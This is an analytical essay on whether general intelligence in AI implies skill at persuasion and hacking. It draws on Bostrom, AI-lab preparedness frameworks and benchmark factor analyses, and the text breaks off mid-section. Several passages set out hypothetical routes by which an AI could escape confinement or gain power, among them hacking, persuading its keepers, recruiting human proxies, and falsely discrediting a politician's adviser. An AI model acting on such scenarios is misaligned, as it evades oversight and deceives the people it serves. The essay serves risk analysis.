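# Does high general intelligence imply the ability to persuade people and attack computer systems?

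## What exactly is being claimed?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), general intelligence means competence across many different cognitive tasks. Researchers often summarize a system's general capability as a single score from a wide set of tests. Many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe start with a system that has high general intelligence, then say it can persuade people to help it and break into computers. Writers do not always argue for that step. It may well be sound, but the claim behind it is less definite than it looks, and people who accept or reject it may mean different things by it.

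### Superintelligence and its "superpowers"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify, since it is smart only at chess. Bostrom did not think a single number would be much use in describing such a mind. If a future AI were shown to have an IQ of 6,455, nobody would know what it could do, and it might have only special-purpose tricks for solving intelligence tests. So he listed six tasks that would matter to a system trying to gain power, and called sufficient excellence at any of them a "superpower".

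| Superpower | Skills it involves | What a system could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Programming AI, research on improving minds | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities | Reach distant goals, overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people, rhetoric, persuasion | Recruit human helpers, talk its keepers into releasing it, sway states and organisations |
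| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Steal computing power and money, hijack infrastructure, escape confinement |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Create weapons, surveillance, means of settling space |
| Economic productivity | Skilled intellectual work | Earn money and buy influence, services and hardware |

Social manipulation and hacking have a special place in the list because a program, however good its plans, needs some way to move things in the physical world. Bostrom suggests that it could hack into robotic equipment and automated laboratories, persuade human collaborators to do physical work for it, or make money online and pay for services. If its developers have confined it to an isolated computer, it could also use hacking or persuasion to escape. Bostrom argues that an ordinary screen would be enough equipment if the person looking at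 it can be persuaded. A catastrophe is possible without either ability, but the program would need another way to escape.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that could let someone do something they are not authorised to do. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain access or control. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, relied on this distinction when it first published a scale for the cyberattack abilities of its models, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It left the discovery of vulnerabilities out of the lowest level, on the grounds that the harm comes mainly from building an exploit and using it on a target.

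*Persuasion* is changing what a person believes or does through communication. *Manipulation* is persuasion that works by deceiving people or by exploiting their weaknesses against their interests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar distinction, in which rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the listener's scrutiny, while manipulation undermines the listener's reasoning. Bostrom's "social manipulation" superpower covers both persuasion and manipulation, so a system could have much of it without lying.

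A *world model* is a system's internal representation of how things are and how they change, including how people behave. *Planning* here means choosing an output because of what the system predicts it will cause later. A program that predicts that an apology will calm an angry customer has a small piece of a world model. If it apologises today because it predicts that a calm customer is more likely to renew a contract next month, it is also planning.

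### Ability, inclination and opportunity

A burglary requires ability, inclination and opportunity. A locksmith has the ability to open her neighbour's front door, but she has no inclination to do it. While she is on holiday two hundred miles away, she has no opportunity either, because she would need to be at the door with her tools.

The inference from intelligence to persuasion and hacking is only about ability. Bostrom distinguishes what a superintelligence "could" do from what it "would" do, and he discusses its motives in a separate chapter, where he argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. How often a model tries to manipulate people therefore doesn't show how good it is at manipulation. A model that never tries may be bad at it or may have had training that discourages it, and one that often tries may still be very bad at it. Google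 DeepMind (2026), Google's AI laboratory, therefore measures how well a model manipulates people ("efficacy") separately from how often it tries ("propensity"). Its researchers record people's attitudes, assign them at random to "explicit steering", "non-explicit steering" or a baseline without AI, and then record their attitudes again, along with their behaviour.

Opportunity is easier to overlook. A model that can send a stranger one short message has less opportunity to persuade them than a model that talks with them every evening for a year. Overlooking opportunity also causes part of the disagreement about "superpersuasion" (loosely, persuasion beyond anything humans manage), because some people include bribery and blackmail while others think only of talk. Bribery depends on having money and blackmail on knowing a secret, and intelligence alone provides neither, although a good enough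 hacker might steal both.

### Three readings of "implies"

Somebody who says that high general intelligence implies skill at persuasion and hacking could mean any of these:

- The skills follow by definition.
- They are what one should expect of AI systems as developers build them now.
- They follow only above some level of intelligence.

The claim is nearly true by definition. If the "domains of interest" include persuading people and breaking into computers, then a mind that is bad at both hardly counts as a superintelligence. Bostrom accepts this, writing that a full-blown superintelligence would greatly excel at all six of his tasks. He had been more explicit in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998), which defines a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the most gifted humans in nearly every area, including scientific creativity, wisdom and "social skills".

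But we cannot tell from a definition whether a particular machine meets it. A system that outdid every living mathematician but negotiated clumsily would not be a superintelligence under the 1998 definition, and knowing this would not help us judge how dangerous it is or what its successor will be like. The argument also depends on which definition is used. When *Superintelligence* discusses the relation between intelligence and goals, it uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning. That definition doesn't include charm or rhetoric, so anyone who starts from it has to argue separately that an intelligent system would be persuasive.

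The claim about systems as developers build them now is empirical, and it can be true to a greater or lesser degree. It says that someone who knows only that a new model has done very well on a broad range of tests should expect it to be strong at both hacking and persuasion. That expectation could be right about one ability and wrong about the other. OpenAI allowed for this in 2023, when it graded cybersecurity and persuasion on separate scales, partly because capabilities in different domains do not necessarily improve at the same rate.

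Developers have since taken different approaches to persuasion and cyberattack. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) kept cybersecurity among the categories that the company tracks for severe harm but moved persuasion out, leaving it to rules on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google added a category for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. These decisions depend on how severe and sudden a harm would be as well as on what models can do, but they suggest that neither company regards the two abilities as inseparable.

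The claim also allows the abilities to arrive at different times. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he expects superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025), which describes a program for competitive debating, cites the remark. If Altman is right, general intelligence is not necessary for great persuasiveness, but it could still be sufficient, which is what "implies" means here.

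The remaining claim is about a threshold. On this view, a system might be brilliant at mathematics and poor with people today, but that gap would tell us little about what comes later. Bostrom expects that an AI in the early stages of improving itself could have such a "nerdy" profile. He argues that this need not last, because a system skilled enough at amplifying its own intelligence could develop whatever other abilities it lacked, including empathy and political acumen. He describes those abilities as within the system's "indirect reach". He also thinks a specialised engineering AI could conceivably have only the technology research superpower, though even engineering may require wider abilities, such as working out what users are really asking for.

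The computer scientist Ernest Davis challenged a related assumption, that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. *Superintelligence 8*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his review. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans spectacular power over nature. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might compare to a person as an elephant does to a mouse. This is a good objection to the idea that power rises steadily with intelligence. It is weaker against the idea that power jumps once intelligence passes a threshold, since a long period of growth with little effect, followed by a leap, is roughly what we would expect to see if that were true. But the threshold view is flawed because, unless its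 defenders say roughly where the threshold lies or what signs would precede it, poor performance by existing systems can never count against it.

### How good is good enough?

People use at least three standards for "good at persuasion". A system might match an average person, beat the best human experts, or be able to overcome organised resistance, meaning people and institutions that know something is wrong and are working together to stop it.

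Even average persuasiveness in a model is worth worrying about. OpenAI's 2023 scale had four levels, "low", "medium", "high" and "critical", and a model reached "medium" when its output was about as persuasive as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a typical person. The concern at that level was cost, because such a model would give a scammer or a campaign the equivalent of a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" by April 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

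Some steps in the catastrophe stories require only average human persuasiveness. Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a system orders custom-made DNA by email and then needs one person to mix the vials that arrive. Bostrom notes that gullible internet users are found and talked through simple instructions every day. The scientific part of the plan would require more than average ability. In hacking, however, matching the average person would mean very little, because the average person cannot break into computer systems.

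Bostrom sets a higher bar for a superpower, and a relative one. To excel at social manipulation or hacking, a system must be highly skilled compared with the people on the other side, such as those it tries to influence or computer security experts. Persuasion researchers have begun to make a similar distinction. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) treats beating the average crowd worker and beating elite debaters as separate questions. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's "high" level included a model that can, without human help, find and demonstrate valuable exploits against hardened targets, meaning systems their owners have taken particular care to protect.

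One informal scale of superpersuasion helps show how far apart the standards are. Near the bottom is a competent car salesman, who roughly meets the average standard. Next is a charismatic leader of historic rank, who meets at least the expert standard. Above that is the same leader with a message tailored to each of millions of listeners. Overcoming organised resistance probably requires something like this, since it means persuading many people while others work against it. Higher still is something like a hypnotist who can get people to do a few things they would never normally do. At the top is complete control, where the right sequence of sounds produces any movement the body is capable of. Complete control is very likely impossible, but that is little reassurance because none of Bostrom's scenarios depends on it.

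Success against organised resistance is the hardest standard to test, and the top level of OpenAI's 2023 scale does not quite capture it. A "critical" persuader could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. A "critical" hacker could, among other things, produce working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects. Both descriptions cover success against a target but mostly leave out how everyone else responds. Companies repair their software and disconnect machines, and people who learn that a chatbot has been deceiving their neighbours may stop listening to it.

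*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on AI and political power, recounts a dispute over this question. One side argued that society reacts to strange events and pushes back, whereas a computer can be hacked from one minute to the next. The other side, which the essay defends, replied that dictators have taken over whole countries, so an AI could pick promising human proxies, back several at once and stay with those who make progress. It might need to persuade very few people. The head of an AI company would be an obvious choice, because the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere, and an AI with such an ally could spread exploits through that code.

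The point about key individuals is strong, and it greatly reduces how much persuasion would be needed. The appeal to history is weaker. Most people with a dictator's ambitions fail, as the essay concedes, and those who succeeded had allies, money and a crisis to exploit. The essay's opening argument, "if he could do it so can an ASI" (an artificial superintelligence), assumes that an ASI would be at least as persuasive as the most persuasive people in history, which is the claim in dispute.

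## Why expect a very intelligent system to be good at both?

There are at least five arguments for expecting a very intelligent AI system to be good at both persuasion and hacking. Most are stronger for hacking than for persuasion.

### The definition of superintelligence

1. A superintelligence does far better than people at nearly every mental task they care about.
2. Persuading people and breaking into computers are mental tasks they care about.
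3. So a superintelligence does far better than people at both.

The reasoning is valid, but a definition doesn't establish whether a particular system meets it. If we know only that a system is good at mathematics and code, we can't use this reasoning to judge how persuasive it would be.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assuming ability at others. For example, language models already score above the human average on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go with other abilities, but that link need not hold for a machine that learned in a very different way. They also doubt that any single number could capture general intelligence, because researchers who combined results from many types of task using different but equally reasonable weights would get very different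 totals. They expect AI to be "strange", meaning far better than people at some things and worse at others, sometimes within the same field.

This is a good objection to inferring persuasiveness from mathematical ability, but it isn't very reassuring, because it also applies to inferring that a system lacks one ability because it lacks another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general ability. A model that can't tell a joke might still be very good at getting people to hand over their passwords. Only statistics can show how far abilities rise together.

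A better reason to expect today's models to be somewhat persuasive has more to do with how developers train them than with how intelligent they are. Jones and Bergen (2024) observe in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that one of the main functions of language is to influence what other people believe, and that large language models learn from hundreds of billions of words or more. A model that excels at mathematics has therefore probably also learned from many sales pitches and sermons, an advantage that a system trained only on proofs and code would lack. Developers have also deliberately trained recent models to produce particular psychological reactions in their users.

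### Building the missing skills

Bostrom has an answer to the objection that abilities are uneven, which is that a system could fill in its own gaps.

1. A system that is very good at AI research can build new abilities into itself or its successor.
2. Persuasion and hacking are among the abilities that AI research can build.
3. So a system that is very good at AI research can become good at both, even if it starts out bad at them.

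AI research is the most obvious starting point, but Bostrom suggests that a system with a talent for strategy could start by getting human researchers to concentrate on improving it. *Superintelligence 5*, notes from the reading group on his book, describes three ways a mind might be superintelligent. It might be much faster than ours, be better at thinking, or consist of a great many minds working together. Bostrom similarly thinks that any of these could eventually develop the strengths of the others. He is less sure how long a system might have some superpowers but lack the rest.

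An AI system that is good enough at AI research could plausibly build new abilities, since human researchers do it all the time. Persuasion would be harder to build than hacking, because training a skill usually requires finding out which attempts worked. A system can practise hacking by setting up its own computers, attacking them and seeing the results at once, but it needs people to practise persuasion. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two reasons why learning from the real world is slow: developers have to wait for data, and people may not want a system tested on them while it is still making mistakes.

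*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares how quickly AI systems learned chess and driving. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of trial and correction, but this took more than two decades because errors on the road are dangerous and each round of testing could be only slightly larger than the last.

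A system might get round this by practising on simulated people, with another model playing the listener. But if the simulated people were more gullible or more reasonable than real ones, some of what it learned would be useless outside the simulation. It might also learn from a popular chatbot's many conversations with users, but records of these show whether someone kept replying, and rarely whether they changed their mind or did anything about it a month later. A system could still learn to persuade people, but these problems suggest it would probably do so more slowly than it learned to hack, and with more people in a position to notice.

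The argument also doesn't show when a system would acquire a skill. A system that could acquire one may not have done so yet, and it may never get the chance if its developers don't let it retrain itself or don't give it the computing power.

### Combining the best persuaders

1. Some people are far more persuasive than most.
2. They owe this to skills that a machine could learn.
3. Different persuaders succeed with different people, and a machine could combine their skills.
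4. So a machine could persuade more people than any human can.

This argument is attractive because it relies only on abilities that people have already seen. A man who is unmoved by a famous preacher may do whatever an old army friend suggests, and perhaps nearly everybody is susceptible to someone. The machine would also have advantages that no human persuader has. It could prepare for as long as necessary, it would never lose its temper, and it could rehearse a conversation many times before having it.

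Some sceptics doubt that extraordinary persuasive talent exists. Famous politicians generally rose to power only once or twice, which may mean that they were the right person at the right moment, and there are no good examples of anyone rising repeatedly in very different political systems. In sales, beyond a fairly low level of skill, success depends mostly on finding the right customers and making many attempts. Hypnosis works mainly on people who want it to work. The sceptics add that some activities allow much more skill than others: nobody can play tic-tac-toe much better than a careful child, while a few chess players can beat everyone else. Activities that allow exceptional skill tend to have clear rules, obvious measures of success and little luck, and persuasion has none of these features.

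The evidence from politics is weaker than it looks. People who become dictator of one country rarely try to do it again in another, so we would see few repeated successes whether or not talent mattered. The point about sales is better, but it isn't a reason to worry less about AI. If selling is mostly a matter of finding the right customers and trying often, software is extremely well suited to it.

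I would be wrong to assume, however, that persuasive skills all combine.

People are persuasive partly because of who they are. A former gang member can talk a teenager out of joining a gang partly because he used to be in one. An AI could learn his words, but it would have to lie about its past to get the same effect. Hacking doesn't have this problem, because a server will usually respond to a particular input in the same way whoever sent it. Knowing a lot about phones also doesn't make anyone worse at attacking databases. The argument that an AI could combine the best human skills is therefore stronger for hacking than for persuasion.

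Another objection is that evolution may already have brought human persuasion close to its limit, because persuasive people have probably always had an advantage in finding mates and allies. Evolution did not select people for finding bugs in software. On this view, AI should overtake people at programming and mathematics long before it overtakes them at persuasion.

But evolution also favoured people who were hard to fool, so human persuasive ability may reflect a stalemate between persuaders and listeners rather than a limit on how good a persuader could be. Natural selection also had to work within limits on the brain's size and energy supply. It strongly favoured speed in cheetahs, yet an ordinary car can outrun one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes experiments in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, which shows that those experts had not reached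 any upper limit on persuasion.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, uses "headroom" to mean the room for improvement above human level. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she guesses that there is a lot of headroom in the areas that matter but considers the question open. She expects little where people already get most of the available value, or where further improvement soon becomes intractable, as in predicting chaotic systems. In competitive tasks such as persuasion and hacking, by contrast, being better than an opponent is always useful. But if the opponent improves too, the gains cancel out. Grace imagines a world in which advertisements get much better but people soon become much better at resisting them, and incredible AI prosecutors face incredible AI defence lawyers.

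### Searching for flaws

1. Large programs contain many flaws that nobody has found.
2. An AI system can think of many possible attacks and check them cheaply.
3. An attacker often needs only one attack that works.
4. So a capable enough system will find ways into many programs.

For hacking, this is the strongest of the five arguments. An attacker who has a copy of a program can run it on her own machine, try an input, and see whether the program crashes or reveals data it should protect. She can repeat this with a million different inputs without the owner knowing. If she finds a flaw, she can often exploit it on every unpatched copy of that version.

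Grace's example from mathematics helps explain why one success can matter so much. Suppose several people can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, even by working together. The first AI that can solve one has overtaken everyone, though it is only a little better than the best mathematician. Many projects are different. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace points out that adding John von Neumann, a scientist famous for his intelligence, didn't make it quick. Finding an exploit is more like solving the mathematics problem, because an AI that spots a flaw everyone else has missed can use it even if the world's security experts together know far more.

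Some targets are hard to break into even when the system can easily check whether an attack works. A large program accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so the system needs good ideas about where to look, and general intelligence should help with that. If it can't get a copy of the software, it has to experiment on the target computer itself, where failed attempts may set off alarms. Defenders can also search their own programs for flaws and fix them. The argument is therefore a reason to expect that a very intelligent system could break into many computers, but not that it could break into any particular one.

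Much less of this applies to persuading a particular person. An AI might try to get a company's bookkeeper to send a payment to a new account. If she finds the first email odd, she will read the second more suspiciously, and she may warn her colleagues. She can also stop replying. The AI can't make a copy of her to practise on, and it may not be able to tell how well it is doing, because "I'll look into it" could mean that she is about to pay or about to call the police.

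The search argument does work for persuasion when any victim will do. A scammer can write to ten million strangers, fail with nearly all of them and still make money, since most of the people who see through the message will never meet the few who believe it, and so won't warn them. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario can also try many people, because it only needs somebody to mix some vials. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that has to persuade one particular guard or minister.

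### Speed, copies and memory

1. Software can run faster than a human brain, and its owners can make many copies that share what they learn.
2. Being faster, more numerous and better informed helps with most mental work.
3. So a system with no more skill than a good human professional could still outdo the professionals.

A system could be good at hacking without being a genius if many copies of it worked together. A thousand copies, each as skilled as a competent hacker, could study different parts of a program and share what they found. Speed would also help, because attackers and defenders are often racing to find the same flaw.

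Speed is less useful in conversation, because the listener reads and thinks at a human pace and computing power can't shorten the months it takes to build a friendship. A fast system could still do a lot of thinking between messages. Copying is more useful than speed here. A politician gives everyone in the hall the same speech, but a million copies of a model could have a million private conversations, each with arguments chosen for one listener. Copies tend to write alike, however, so people who learn to recognise one may recognise them all.

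Memory matters for both abilities. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 essay, concedes that mass persuasion would be harder for copies of an AI with no shared memory, though they might coordinate through shared documents. It suggests that governments avoid giving AI systems huge memory banks shared by many departments.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that speed rarely decides the outcome outside games such as chess. Few real tasks require superhuman reactions, and when one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast part and keep control of the overall task. They expect trained people to remain about as good as AI at forecasting political events and at persuading others to act against their own interests. Their point about speed is more convincing for conversation than for cyberattacks,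 where a few hours between the discovery of a flaw and its repair can matter a great deal.

### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also have an objection that applies to all five arguments. They say that what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and that human power doesn't come mainly from intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can change the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. AI is one of those tools, so the right comparison is between an AI and people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which the AI would be the more intelligent of the two.

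Grace makes a similar case. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an American of average intelligence can now order drinks from across the oceans. She cites a rough estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 today earns between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of world domination. Grace doubts that people are too similar in ability for such comparisons to be informative about machines, because the gap between mediocre and excellent human performance is often wide. For example, chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not reach the world champion's level until 1997.

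The distinction between intelligence and power is valid, but it mainly concerns what happens after a system has learned to persuade and hack. It shows that these skills might not be enough to overpower people with similar tools, not that an intelligent system would be bad at them. Persuasion and hacking are also unusual because they can be used to take control of other people's tools, so being good at them is probably more likely to lead to power than being good at mathematics, for example.

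Nor does giving people equal tools always remove an AI's advantage. Grace expects AI agents to keep a substantial advantage over people with tools in rapid interaction with humans and in strategic situations that change quickly. A live conversation is an example of the first, and a cyberattack in progress is an example of the second. Bostrom's standard for a superpower is also demanding. *Superintelligence 8* interprets a superpower as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, which would include everyone else's AI. A system that met this standard would by definition outdo people with tools, but none of the five arguments shows how much intelligence a system would need to meet it.

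The AI tools a person relies on may even be the ones persuading them. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician who ignores an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, after which the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen to the AI. When it later claims, falsely, that a longtime adviser is disloyal, the politician has good reason to believe it, and the reports that seem to confirm the claim have also come from AI. The essay argues that it is a mistake to picture the AI as a salesman. The AI in this example doesn't need to be eloquent, because it has been right about other things and controls much of what the politician reads.

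Trust earned through good advice is probably the most direct link between general intelligence and influence over people, since the more useful a system is, the more people lose by ignoring it. Deference to a competent adviser is arguably different from persuasive skill, and democracies have survived plenty of untrustworthy human advisers. But unlike a human adviser, an AI could work in thousands of offices at once and summarise every document that a suspicious employer might use to check up on it. Gaining influence this way is slow and depends on people's cooperation. As Grace points out, people may prefer not to use systems whose values they can't verify, even when those systems do good work. An AI that is talking to someone for the first time also has no record of good advice to rely on.

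## Do different abilities rise together in AI systems?

If AI systems that do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, a high general score is a reason to expect skill at persuasion and hacking, even in a model that nobody has tested for either. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained this. Researchers have now applied his approach to AI models and found a strong general factor, but they disagree about what causes it, and their tests barely measure persuasion.

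### How to look for a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a standard test that many models have taken. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculate a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation near 1 means models with high scores on one test tend to have high scores on the other, 0 means there is no such relationship, and −1 means scores on one test go down as scores on the other go up. A rank correlation uses only how the models rank on each test.

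*Principal component analysis* summarises the whole table by giving each test a weight and adding up each model's weighted scores. The weights are those that make these totals, called the first component, differ as much as possible between models. Researchers then calculate the share of the variance, or spread, in the scores that this component accounts for. If the share is large and every test has a positive weight, the models differ mainly in being better or worse on all the tests, which is what people mean by a general factor. A second component summarises the largest pattern in what remains. *Factor analysis* is similar but uses only the variance that tests have in common.

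Here is an invented example with four models and three tests:

| Model | Released | Maths | Coding | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2022 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 2022 | 20 | 25 | 10 |
| C | 2026 | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| D | 2026 | 90 | 85 | 80 |

Maths and persuasion scores rise together across all four models, with a correlation of 0.96, but they move in opposite directions between models of the same age. The first component accounts for about 98% of the variance across all four models, and all three tests have positive weights. Yet B was better than A at maths and worse at persuasion, and the same was true of D compared with C. Anyone choosing between two models of the same age should therefore expect the one that is better at maths to be less persuasive. If we subtract each year's average from the scores, the correlation between maths and persuasion falls to −1, while maths and coding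 still rise together.

The first correlation was so high only because models improved at everything between 2022 and 2026. Almost any two abilities that improved over those years would correlate, even if they were unrelated. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in a primary school because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

### What the scores show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. It sorted the benchmarks into four categories: maths, coding, reasoning and "other". The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on a coding test predicts its rank on a maths test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Epoch warns that release dates inflate some of these figures. One of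 its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in much the same order on almost any test.

Principal component analysis gives a similar result. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance, and all its weights are positive and fairly similar. The second component is much weaker and only borderline significant. Models that score highly on it are good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing office work over many steps, but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

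Because benchmarks agree so well, Epoch can combine them into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. The method resembles chess ratings. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and a slope *α* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark climb as capability increases. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

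predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α(C − D) is 2, it should score 88%, and if it is −1, 27%. Epoch AI fits these values to the scores it has, which lets it compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Epoch AI calls over-simplified. A model that is outstanding in one narrow field may get a low ECI.

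Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, connects these results to Spearman's *g*. In people, the first component of a set of mental tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Among 19 AI models that had taken the same five benchmarks, it accounted for 90%. This higher share doesn't mean that AI models have more general intelligence than people, because five benchmarks on knowledge, mathematics, science and code are a narrow set, and the models' release dates also affect the result. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%. The real data are therefore much less extreme than the invented table, because models of a similar age still tend to be good or bad at all five benchmarks together.

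A larger analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), reached a similar conclusion, though its estimate of the size of the effect was less certain. It used a July 2026 snapshot of twelve benchmarks and 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. In a separate factor analysis, adjusting for release date reduced the main factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no drop at all or one more than twice as large. If newer models really have become more capable in general, the adjustment also removes some of the general capability that researchers are trying to measure.

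Krakauer also thinks that the general factor has weakened as companies have specialised. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when developers were mostly training bigger models on more data, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. Among those released over the next six months, it accounted for 77%. Each figure comes from only seven models, so the decline may be due to which models he had scores for. Zhu's later and much larger sample still had one dominant factor, so specialisation has probably not gone very far.

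### Which models, and which tests?

The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival way of describing what AI systems can do, argues that factor analysis works better for people than for AI. The structure of human abilities is stable, and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests, whereas AI models change every few months and researchers mostly use whatever benchmarks are available.

Their most important point is that these methods can detect only differences between the models in the table. Every recent chatbot can write grammatical English, so the analysis won't detect that ability. It will also miss any ability that none of them has. A general factor therefore can't show whether the next model will have some new and dangerous skill.

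Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and treated this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. An earlier analysis of 29 models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight. The ADeLe Team attributes these differences mainly to the choice of models and tests, but Zhu points out that the number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding when a factor is too weak to count.

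A single ranking is even harder to defend when it includes people as well as models. Most people do very well on certain visual puzzles but little better than chance on graduate science questions, while the opposite is true of many models, so no single number can rank the two groups correctly on both tests.

Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is often a stand-in for a model's size, so it may not be an ability. Large models do better on most tests, and their higher scores would produce a strong general factor even if size improved each skill in a different way. Kearns proposes estimating the effect of size separately and then looking for abilities in the results.

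The ADeLe Team instead chooses the abilities first. It defines 18, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences, and rates how much of each a task requires. It then compares those ratings with a model's ability profile to predict how the model will perform on tasks it has never seen. This avoids the problem of abilities that every model shares, but someone still has to decide which abilities to include.

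These criticisms are good reasons not to take the number of factors very seriously, but they are weaker objections to the claim that a general score is useful for prediction. Zhu tried to predict scores on each of four benchmarks of paid work and multi-step tasks from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation, and using three factors instead raised this only to 81%. But the eleven always included the other three benchmarks of this kind, so the result doesn't show that the average would predict something as different as persuasion.

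### One underlying ability, or many separate improvements?

Psychologists distinguish between *g* as a statistical summary of test results and *g* as something in the mind that causes them. The same distinction matters for AI. An AI system may improve on many different tests because its general ability has increased, or because its developers trained it separately for each kind of task.

In what Epoch calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance at everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve. They rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all of them.

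Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, however, training a model only to be better at mathematics would also make it better at manipulating people. In the contingent world, that would happen only if somebody also trained it to manipulate people or to do something similar enough. This limit is less reassuring for hacking than for persuasion, because developers already spend heavily on training models to write and repair code, which is close to hacking.

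Abilities have risen together in some AI systems but not in others. The Go program AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

Epoch regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's hard work on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the pattern had mostly lasted, although two recent models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had maths scores within a point of their general scores. Anthropic may have started working harder on maths, or maths may have improved along with everything else. Epoch also mentions developers' large investments in training data for particular industries. This fits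 the contingent world, but a company might buy such data even if training on it also improved other skills.

A better test would use a task so unusual that no developer is likely to have trained for it. If scores on it rose with general capability, that would favour the deep world. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question, but it has some relevant evidence. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, and they do nearly as well at a large programming task in obscure languages as in popular ones. So they can clearly apply what they learn to some unfamiliar problems. Epoch is less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, which include changing someone's mind.

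### Training in one field and testing in another

The most direct way to distinguish the two worlds is to train a model in one field and see what else improves. Several groups have done this using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and how they scored answers. They trained one copy on competition maths and used a program to check its final answers. They trained another on open-ended chat and used a second AI model, trained on human preferences, to score its replies.

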